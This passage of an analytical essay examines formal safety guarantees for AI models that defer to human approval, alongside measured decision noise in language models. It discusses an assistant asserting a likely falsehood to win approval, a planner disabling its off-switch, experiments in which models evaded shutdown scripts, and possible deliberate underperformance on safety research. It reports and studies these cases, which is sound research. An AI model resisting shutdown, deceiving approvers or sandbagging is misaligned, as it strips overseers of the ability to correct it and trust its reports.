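Similar comparisons replace false messages with true ones and high-impact messages with harmless ones. But an assistant that can't see everything doesn't always know which of its messages are false. Suppose it is 95 per cent sure that nobody needs a certain file, and the human will approve deleting the file only if the assistant states as fact that nobody needs it. Deletion is worth 1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false, or 0.9 on average, and keeping the file is worth 0. The 5 per cent chance of a falsehood subtracts only 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, so the assistant does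 best by making the claim. A heavier weight on truthfulness would prevent this, but the assistant would still risk a falsehood if its doubt were small enough.

### How much error one round can absorb

Let P be the probability that a slightly faulty assistant fails to wait. Waiting in those cases would raise its expected reward by at least PΔ₁. If its plan is within ε of the best one, this gain can't exceed ε, so P is at most ε/Δ₁. The same argument applies to falsehoods and harmful impact, and adding the three limits gives Nayebi's Theorem 2:

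Pr(violation) ≤ Cε, where C = 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃.

In the theorem, ε is the planning error plus four times the modelling error. The planning error is the expected reward the assistant loses by choosing imperfectly, and the modelling error is the largest gap between its learned reward and the true reward in any situation. If every margin is at least 1 and ε is 0.01, the chance of a violation is at most 3 per cent.

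Four times the modelling error is more than necessary. The theorem measures planning error by the true reward, which gives the limit ε/Δ₁ without any modelling term. A real planner maximises the learned reward. If we measure its planning error by that reward, each of the two plans being compared can be misjudged by up to the modelling error, so adding twice the modelling error is enough.

Even so, the objectives must be very accurate. With weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, an error of 0.01 in every objective can add up to a modelling error of 0.2. That makes ε at least 0.8, which puts the bound above 100 per cent. Reducing the bound to 1 per cent would require every objective to be accurate to about 0.00005. Doubling all the weights doesn't help, because it doubles the effect of the errors as well as the margins. With the best possible weights, the required accuracy is still about 0.0002.

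Deference is easier to measure than the other objectives because a program can record whether the assistant waited. A designer can therefore raise the weight on deference without adding much modelling error. If an assistant with logit noise chooses among waiting, acting and switching itself off, and the margin for waiting is 10β, it fails to wait at most about once in 11,000 decisions. Trembles are equally common at any weight, so larger margins don't help against them, and the planning error grows with the margin.

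### Average error and worst-case error

Nayebi's abstract describes objectives learned to a small mean-squared error, but the theorems require a limit on the error in every possible situation, which is much stronger. The proof uses only the average error in the situations that the assistant reaches and those it would reach if it replaced its violations with safe choices.

A small average error on training data still isn't enough, because an assistant that maximises a learned reward seeks out situations where that reward is too high. Suppose it can send 10,000 messages and judges all of them correctly except one falsehood, which it counts as true. With a weight of 4 on truthfulness, the error on that message is 8, but the average over all messages is only 0.0008. If the falsehood helps slightly more with the task than any true message does, the assistant will send it every time, and the average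 error for the messages it sends will be 8.

A small average error in training is enough if the assistant's behaviour stays close enough to its training data. If neither the assistant nor its corrected version is more than 100 times as likely as the training data to produce any given situation, an average error of 0.0001 in training means an average error of at most 0.01 in use. Showing that this limit holds for a new deployment may be as hard as measuring the errors directly.

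Some recent evidence also suggests that average accuracy is a poor guide. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compares measures of how accurately they rank those answers. Measures that accounted for the harm of each error were better at predicting which reward model would produce the better language model.

### Why the guarantee weakens over many rounds

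In Nayebi's many-round version, the assistant adds up its rewards over T rounds with a discount factor γ. Any agents it creates inherit the same five objectives. Theorem 3 limits the chance of any violation during the T rounds to

ε × C′ × (1 − γ^(−T))/(1 − γ^(−1)).

C′ is like C but uses smaller margins, and ε now includes the modelling error for all future rounds. The last factor equals 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1). It appears because the theorem measures planning error once, at the start, so later violations count for less, as they do for self-modifying agents. For five rounds with γ = 0.1, the factor is 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111.

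A second difficulty is that waiting now could change what happens in every later round. Let M be the largest possible reward in one round, α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. In the worst case, the change lowers every later reward by 2M, which amounts to 2Mγ/(1 − γ) after discounting. The theorem therefore requires each margin to exceed

ε₀ = 2Mγ/(1 − γ).

The newest version of the paper, from the proceedings of a January 2026 workshop, has the same condition. Increasing the weights doesn't always satisfy the condition, because it also increases M.

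The margin for avoiding impact already puts a limit on γ. This margin is smaller than α₄, because c is at most 1. Since α₁, α₂ and α₃ are all larger than α₄, M is more than 4α₄. The condition therefore implies

α₄ > Δ₃ > 2Mγ/(1 − γ) > 8α₄γ/(1 − γ),

so 1 − γ must be greater than 8γ, which means that γ is below 1/9.

The margin for waiting lowers the limit on γ further. The weights α₂, α₃ and α₄ already exceed ε₀. For Δ₁ to exceed ε₀ too, α₁ must be greater than α₃ + α₄/2 + ε₀/2, and therefore greater than 2ε₀. The weights then add up to more than 5ε₀, so M is more than 10Mγ/(1 − γ), and γ must be below 1/11. Weights close to 2, 1, 1 and 1, with almost no weight on the task, come close to this limit.

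| Discount factor γ | Factor for 5 rounds | Factor for 10 rounds | Can the margins be large enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 101 million | 10¹⁸ | Yes |
| 0.09 | 16,749 | 2.8 billion | Barely |
| 0.1 | 11,111 | 1.1 billion | No |
| 0.5 | 31 | 1,023 | No |
| 0.99 | 5.1 | 10.5 | No |

The theorem therefore applies only to assistants for which all future rounds together matter less than a tenth as much as the current one. This excludes an agent that plans a project over hundreds of steps, which needs a discount factor close to 1. Even for the assistants the theorem covers, the guarantee disappears within a few rounds unless the error is tiny. With γ = 0.09 and weights close to 2, 1, 1 and 1, the bound for five rounds is about 4.6 million times ε.

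Nayebi says in an appendix that suitable weights exist for γ up to 1/3, but the calculation raises the weight on low impact without also raising the three weights that must stay above it. For higher discount factors, Nayebi suggests limiting the total reward in each round (reward clipping). But if rewards lie between −R and R, no margin can be larger than 2R. The condition requires a margin above 2Rγ/(1 − γ), which is at least 2R once γ reaches 1/2, so clipping can't help at that point or beyond.

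The printed proof also has a small gap. It subtracts the whole possible future loss even when a violation is unlikely, but later treats that loss as if it had been multiplied by the probability of a violation. Multiplying is correct, because replacing a violation with waiting changes the future only when the violation would have happened.

### What a patient assistant might do

The limit on γ is more than a weakness of the proof. The assistant can satisfy the safety objectives in each round without planning ahead, but it maximises their discounted sum, so it may break a rule now to earn more safety reward later.

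Suppose γ is 0.99, the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and there are five rounds. The human will shut the assistant down permanently if it asks for approval in the first round, but would approve everything after that. The task result is the same either way. By acting without asking, the assistant loses at most 22 in the first round (14 for deference, 5 for switch access and 3 for impact). It then earns 7 for waiting in each of the four remaining rounds, which is worth about 27 after discounting. Nayebi's definitions appear to give an assistant that has shut down 0 for deference, because it is no longer waiting. On that reading, the best plan is to disable the switch so that it can keep earning rewards for deference.

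A designer could remove this incentive by giving an assistant that shuts down on request the highest possible safety score in every later round. An assistant that always followed the rules would then have the highest safety score whether or not anyone shut it down, so breaking a rule could improve only its task results. That improvement is worth at most 2Bα₅/(1 − γ), or 200Bα₅ when γ is 0.99, and large enough safety weights would outweigh it. This argument holds for any γ below 1, though larger safety weights also make errors in the safety objectives more serious.

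The exponential factor is avoidable too. If the assistant replans every round, and each plan is within ε of the best one then available, the factor is T. A 3 per cent limit per round then becomes 15 per cent over five rounds. To keep the total below 1 per cent over 10,000 rounds with C = 3, ε would have to be about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

Hudson also rewards an agent for accepting correction, but sets the discount factor to zero and puts the long-term value of each action into a prediction. Nayebi's task objective could include a similar prediction if the prediction stayed between −B and B. The assistant could then plan for the long term with no reason to trade safety now for safety later.

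### A human who notices bad plans

An assistant that always waits for human approval can still do harm if the human approves bad plans. In one of Nayebi's examples, a plan is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the human approves everything, so the result is −2 even though the assistant follows every rule.

Nayebi borrows two assumptions, caution and vigilance, from *Human Control* (2023), a paper on when people can safely instruct an AI system to shut down, to guarantee that the human benefits on average. Caution means that immediate shutdown is worth at least 0 on average. Vigilance means that the human orders a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, it is worth more than going ahead. *Human Control* predicts that existing methods will fall short in some cases because vigilance is so hard to guarantee.

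Human error therefore doesn't affect whether the assistant waits, but it does affect whether waiting does any good. If shutdown is worth 0, the average result is

(share of good plans approved) × E[gain] − (share of bad plans approved) × E[loss].

The testers in Anthropic's study approved about 86 per cent of dangerous commands, and people in ordinary use approve about 97 per cent of requests. At those rates, an assistant that always waits for approval does good on average only if its plans' expected loss is less than about 1.13 times their expected gain. If the human caught every harmful plan, the assistant would never do harm on average, however bad its plans were.

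Theorem 2 extends the guarantee to a single round with a faulty assistant. Let g be the average task value when the assistant follows the rules. The human still benefits as long as the chance of a violation is at most g/(B + g). With B = 1 and g = 0.1, this limit is about 9 per cent.

The many-round guarantee of benefit is practically vacuous because it compares the assistant with immediate shutdown, which might be worth as much as B, the highest possible value, in every round. The guarantee therefore requires the worst average result in any safe round to reach B, and even then the formula allows no error. If shutdown were worth 0 in every round, the same argument would need only a positive result in each safe round and a small enough chance of a violation.

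Theorem 3 also bounds the probability of gradual loss of control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If the assistant commits no violations, the probability that this measure exceeds λ within T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/(2T)). For nearly complete loss of control (λ close to 1) within five rounds, the bound is about 90 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as the number of rounds grows.

### From theorem to working system

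The July 2025 version called the design implementable and proposed ways to measure each objective in a language model. For example, designers could measure truthfulness by checking the model's claims against retrieved documents, and deference by the probability the model assigns to stopping. The 2026 version says the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models and that learning the objectives is the next step. In a January 2026 talk, Nayebi said that whether a given failure probability is acceptable depends on where people use the system.

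Other researchers are working on ways to enforce priorities without large weights. *CONCUR* (2026) applies a priority among rewards directly to the scores of each pair of responses during training. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) discusses masking, which removes forbidden actions from the agent's choices while it continues to learn. An agent can't choose a masked action by mistake, however noisy its decisions are. Masking could stop Nayebi's assistant from acting without approval, but it would stop falsehoods only if the mask could detect them.

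Nayebi also considers attackers who change an assistant's objectives, and proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break the rules. Nayebi instead proposes auditing agents over a limited number of steps. In the proof, the auditor runs noisy simulations and declares the agent safe if the estimated chance of a violation is below one quarter. An agent that broke the rules in 1 per cent of runs would usually pass. Even an auditor that recognised every violation would need about 300 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one from such an agent.

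## How noisy present AI systems are

Some safety results hold even if an agent makes a mistake in one of every three decisions, while others hold only if it makes fewer than one in a million. Researchers have begun to measure how often language models fail to choose their own best option, and to test whether trembles or logit noise describe these errors. Neither fits well, because the models respond to payoffs less regularly than logit noise requires, and their error rates vary too much with wording and circumstances to be trembles at a fixed rate.

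### Consistent preferences, unreliable choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. They put each pair in both orders and fitted a utility to each of 500 outcomes. In their formula, the utility of an outcome x varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The model then chooses x over y with probability

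Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is again the area under the standard normal curve.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes produced a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets.

Models that produce cycles less than 1 per cent of the time may still err in more than 1 per cent of their choices. A cycle among three outcomes requires either a mistake about the two furthest apart or mistakes about both neighbouring pairs. Suppose a model has logit noise of scale β, and each of three outcomes is better than the next by 2.6β. The model will produce a cycle just under 1 per cent of the time, but it will pick the worse of two neighbouring outcomes about 7 per cent of the time.

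Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named their own highest-utility option only a little over 60 per cent of the time. The same amount of noise could explain this. With logit noise and ten options, an agent picks the best option 60 per cent of the time if its utility is 2.6β higher than that of each of the others.

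A utility function therefore summarises these models' preferences quite well, as the theorems require, but the models don't reliably act on it. The data agree in direction with at least one theorem, goal preservation, because larger models were more averse to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. These were only stated preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues do not take them as evidence that present models resist changes to their values.

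Some departures from ideal rationality are systematic rather than random. When GPT-4o chose between money now and more money later, its choices fitted a hyperbolic discount curve much better than a constant discount factor. For example, an agent that divides an amount t months away by 1 + t/4 prefers $1,200 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, but 12 months later it prefers the $1,000. An observer could mistake this reversal for noise, although it is completely predictable.

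Measuring rare mistakes takes many repetitions. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied the same method to 144 scenarios, with ten answers for each of 10,296 pairs. A model that errs 5 per cent of the time would give the right answer all ten times for 60 per cent of pairs. To be 95 per cent confident that a model errs less than once in 10,000 decisions, a tester would need about 30,000 answers without a mistake.

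Extrapolating from common mistakes to rare ones is risky too. Suppose a model errs 10 per cent of the time at some margin. At four times that margin, logit noise implies one error in about 6,600 choices, while normally distributed noise implies one in about 7 million.

### Logit noise in games

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had seven language models play 1,855 games against one another or copies of themselves. In a bluffing game, each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns 3 points, but a player caught bluffing loses 4.

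Five of the models gave enough usable answers to estimate their noise. The table converts the published values of λ into β. The last column shows how often each model would choose the worse of two claims that differed by 3.4 points, roughly the average gap between the best and worst claims available.

| Model | λ | β, in points | Error rate at a margin of 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 | 0.90 | 2% |
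| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 1.18 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 1.30 | 7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 | 1.61 | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 1.89 | 14% |

Pechon-Elkins and Chun warn against treating these numbers as measures of rationality. Their fit used payoffs from an earlier description of the game, which differed from the payoffs the models played for. On choices held back from the fit, a fixed bluffing rate predicted each model's behaviour at least as well as the logit formula. Claude Haiku bluffed 50 per cent of the time with a 1, 82 per cent with a 2 and 88 per cent with a 3. In the equilibrium they calculated, players always bluff with a 1 or a 2 and never with a 3.

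The models also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more in any single round by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. They cooperated in about 90 per cent of the rounds in which they gave a usable answer. Yet the fitted λ was at most 0.002, which makes β at least 500 points in a game with payoffs between 0 and 5, and that much noise would mean choosing almost at random. The mismatch probably arises because defection scores higher in most rounds under the payoff formula used for the fit, and logit noise can't represent an agent that steadily picks the lower-scoring option. A very large β may therefore mean that the analyst has misunderstood what the agent values.

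The wording of a game can affect a model's choices more than the payoffs do. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the bluffing game in drier language, GPT-4o-mini's rate of bluffing with a low number rose from 8 per cent to about 66 per cent, while Claude Haiku's stayed at about 59 per cent. The new descriptions also dropped the word "bluff" and displayed the range of allowed claims more prominently, so it isn't clear which change caused the rise. Logit noise with a fixed β predicts no change, because the payoffs stayed the same.

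One kind of failure did resemble Selten's trembles, because it had nothing to do with the payoffs. Kimi K2 often used up its word limit on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer. The software then filled in a default move, a claim of 1 in the bluffing game and defection in the prisoner's dilemma. An earlier version of the paper had interpreted those defections as clever strategy. A programmer had chosen which move these failures would produce, and a safety designer could do the same by making an agent stop whenever its answer is empty.

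Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, compared people and AI models in the same twelve two-action games. Six OpenAI models, the newest being GPT-5, made 201,600 decisions. They measured fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when a prediction matches the observed frequencies exactly. The best logit predictions had an average divergence of 0.009 for people and 0.243 for pairs of AI models.

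Each AI pair supplied only 200 observations, but chance variation in a sample of that size would add less than 0.01. The human figures average over many people, whose individual differences partly cancel, and this probably makes the logit formula look more accurate than it is. Even so, a method that works well for groups of people clearly works much less well for these models. In a different game with three actions, pairs of GPT-5 models played the only pure-strategy equilibrium 98 to 99 per cent of the time. The same system can be almost ideal in one game and far from ideal in another, so a β measured in one game is a poor guide to β in another.

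### Why temperature is confounded with β

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. It gives every possible token a score s, and the software picks a token with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where T is a setting called the sampling temperature. This is the logit formula again. If the score of each answer happened to be its value divided by some number b, the model would choose with logit noise of size

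β = b × T.

Choices recorded at one temperature determine only this product. Pechon-Elkins and Chun used a temperature of 1 and Zhao and colleagues used 0.8, so the same model would look less noisy in the second experiment because of the temperature alone. Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested Claude Haiku at four temperatures, but ten games at each were too few to separate the two effects.

A designer can reduce β by lowering the temperature, but this removes only the randomness of sampling. If a model gives the better of two one-token answers a probability of 90 per cent at a temperature of 1, it will choose that answer 98.8 per cent of the time at 0.5 and always at 0. If it gives the better answer a probability of only 40 per cent at 1, it will always choose the worse answer at 0. When a model reasons before it answers, temperature also changes the reasoning, so this relationship between temperature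 and choice may not hold.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a robot should stop at a line but stops 3 cm past it on average, with a standard deviation of 4 cm. Its average squared error is 3² + 4² = 25, and random variation accounts for 16 of that, or 64 per cent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, call this share error-incoherence. They estimated it for several models on tasks that included science questions, software bugs and questions about AI risk, usually from at least 30 attempts at each one.

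Errors became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but Hägele and colleagues also found that when a model answered the same question several times, its longer answers had more random errors than its shorter ones, despite being about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall than smaller ones. Their remaining errors were more systematic on easy questions, but equally random or slightly more random on the hardest questions.

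In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks reduced their systematic error faster than their random error, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. If capable agents develop in this way, a theorem about ideal agents could correctly predict what they tend to do well before they do it reliably.

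The random share can also be misleading, because it can rise even as a system gets closer to ideal. If the robot's average overshoot fell to 1 cm and its standard deviation to 2 cm, its total error would drop from 25 to 5, but the random share would rise from 64 to 80 per cent.

Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But most of their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe training had rewarded roughly what people wanted. They acknowledge that systematic error could dominate if training rewarded the wrong thing, the case that worries people who study power-seeking and shutdown.

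What counts as random also depends on what the tester varies. For some of the questions, Hägele and colleagues changed the examples in the prompt from one attempt to the next, so a predictable reaction to an example counted as random. Likewise, GPT-4o-mini's sensitivity to how the bluffing game is described would look systematic to a tester who used one description and random to one who mixed several.

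When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same science question, the random part of the error shrank in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the systematic part didn't change. Averaging doesn't work for actions an agent can't undo, such as permanently deleting files.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Selten's trembles and quantal response equilibrium both assume that players make mistakes independently. Two copies of one model sample their answers separately, so their random choices on any single prompt are independent. But they share the same weights and therefore the same misjudgements, so they tend to fail on the same prompts.

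Suppose a model that checks code misses 1 per cent of serious faults. Three such checkers whose errors were independent would all miss a given fault only one time in a million. But if 90 per cent of the misses are faults that every copy of the model overlooks, three copies will all miss about 0.9 per cent of serious faults, and a hundred copies would do no better.

Shared mistakes are less of a problem when a single error is enough to cause harm. If ten supervisors each had an independent 1 per cent chance of pressing the warehouse robot's switch by accident, the chance of at least one press would be 9.6 per cent. If the supervisors were copies of one model that always made the same mistakes at the same time, it would be 1 per cent. Sharing weights makes copies worse backups for one another, but it also means that errors occur on fewer separate occasions.

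Running the same model on every robot also concentrates the risk. If each of 10,000 separately trained robots has a 1 per cent chance of permanently overvaluing the cover on its switch, about 100 of them will. If they all run the same model, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 10,000 will.

Using models from different companies may help less than it seems. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models grow, probably because they learn from overlapping data. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that the errors of more capable models also become more alike.

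Zhao and colleagues propose an equilibrium in which players' choices can depend on one another. It fitted AI play slightly better than logit noise did, with a divergence of 0.235 instead of 0.243. The better fit isn't evidence of shared mistakes, because each model decided in a separate request with no common signal, and the new equilibrium has more adjustable parameters. To measure shared mistakes, a tester would need to give several copies of a model the same varied set of cases and record which cases each copy got wrong.

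### Telling noise from motive

An agent that ignores a shutdown request may have made a random error, misunderstood the request or preferred to continue. How often this happens can help identify the cause, because logit noise with two options never produces a mistake more than half the time.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and went on to later problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

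The models resisted shutdown too often for slips to explain it, and the rate also changed with their instructions. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5, 2 per cent for o3 and 72 per cent for Grok 4. Explaining that this applied even if shutdown interrupted the task lowered Grok 4's rate only to 67 per cent, but telling it to put shutdown above everything else lowered the rate to 2 per cent. Under the logit formula, the first of these two changes moved Grok 4's margin by about 0.2β and the second by about 4.6β.

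The models' resistance to shutdown could reflect self-preservation or an attempt to finish the maths problems. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 Google DeepMind investigation by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same set-up. It attributed the resistance to a misguided attempt to complete what the model treated as its main goal. The resistance disappeared once the prompt specified that shutdown took priority.

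According to Thorstad, resistance also disappeared when Rajamanoharan and Nanda told models they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. Models that wanted to survive should have resisted harder when the loss was permanent. The result is good evidence against a strong survival motive in that experiment, though the clearer prompt might also have made the models more likely to recognise that they were being tested.

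An agent that prefers finishing its task to being interrupted has the kind of preference the shutdown theorems assume, even if it has no wish to survive. The experiments suggest that some models had such a preference and that a clear enough instruction could outweigh it.

Tests of newer models found much less resistance. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of unfinished tasks and asked seven models to respond. Each model could check a digital signature to see whether the request was genuine. Testing all seven models on 150 tasks, with six kinds of request and ten positions in each recording, made 63,000 tests. The table shows how often models failed to stop and lists four of them separately.

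| | Software bugs | Command-line tasks | Recorded developer sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Slips could explain rates this low, but a simple tremble would be equally common everywhere. On command-line tasks, Qwen failed to stop 21.6 per cent of the time when the request came early in the recording and 2.9 per cent when it came near the end, mainly because it was less likely to call late requests suspicious. DeepSeek's failure rate on software bugs rose from 1.6 per cent for early requests to 6.1 per cent for late ones. Across the models, claims that the work was nearly finished also became more common towards the end of those recordings.

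Some failures look like pure slips. In 18.5 per cent of the developer-session failures whose stated reasons Biyani and colleagues classified, the model agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone. That is about one response in 400. In other cases, the model's stated reason was that the task came first. About 61 per cent of the failures in these sessions happened after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about the sender can't easily explain them. Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's stated reason may not be its actual motive.

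False beliefs mattered more when models had no way to check signatures. Fable 5's failure rate on command-line tasks was then 23 per cent, and Qwen's was 47.5 per cent. When Biyani and colleagues hid 32 fake shutdown requests in files, Fable 5 obeyed only one and Qwen none. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had failed to stop for only 4 per cent of real requests, obeyed 26 of the fakes. The models seem to differ in how far they trust unsigned messages, and a signature helps by giving them better information.

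Why a model ignores a request affects what an overseer should do next. If it ignores 0.8 per cent of requests because of independent slips, repeating the request would leave about six failures in 100,000. If it ignores them because it prioritises finishing the task, the second request will probably fail too. Biyani and colleagues ran each exact test only once per model, so their results don't show how often a second request would work.

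What looks like a lack of skill can also result from a model's motives. Suppose a model completes 10 per cent of a set of coding tasks presented as safety research, but 20 per cent of equally hard tasks presented as ordinary programming. Difficulty can't explain the gap. The model may object to the work and be holding back, or the description may confuse it.

A single failed task would not reveal the pattern. If the tasks were independent, a tester would need about 200 in each condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of this size at the 5 per cent significance level. If the model did object to the work, its poor results would not be mistakes by its own standards, so reducing its decision noise would not improve them.
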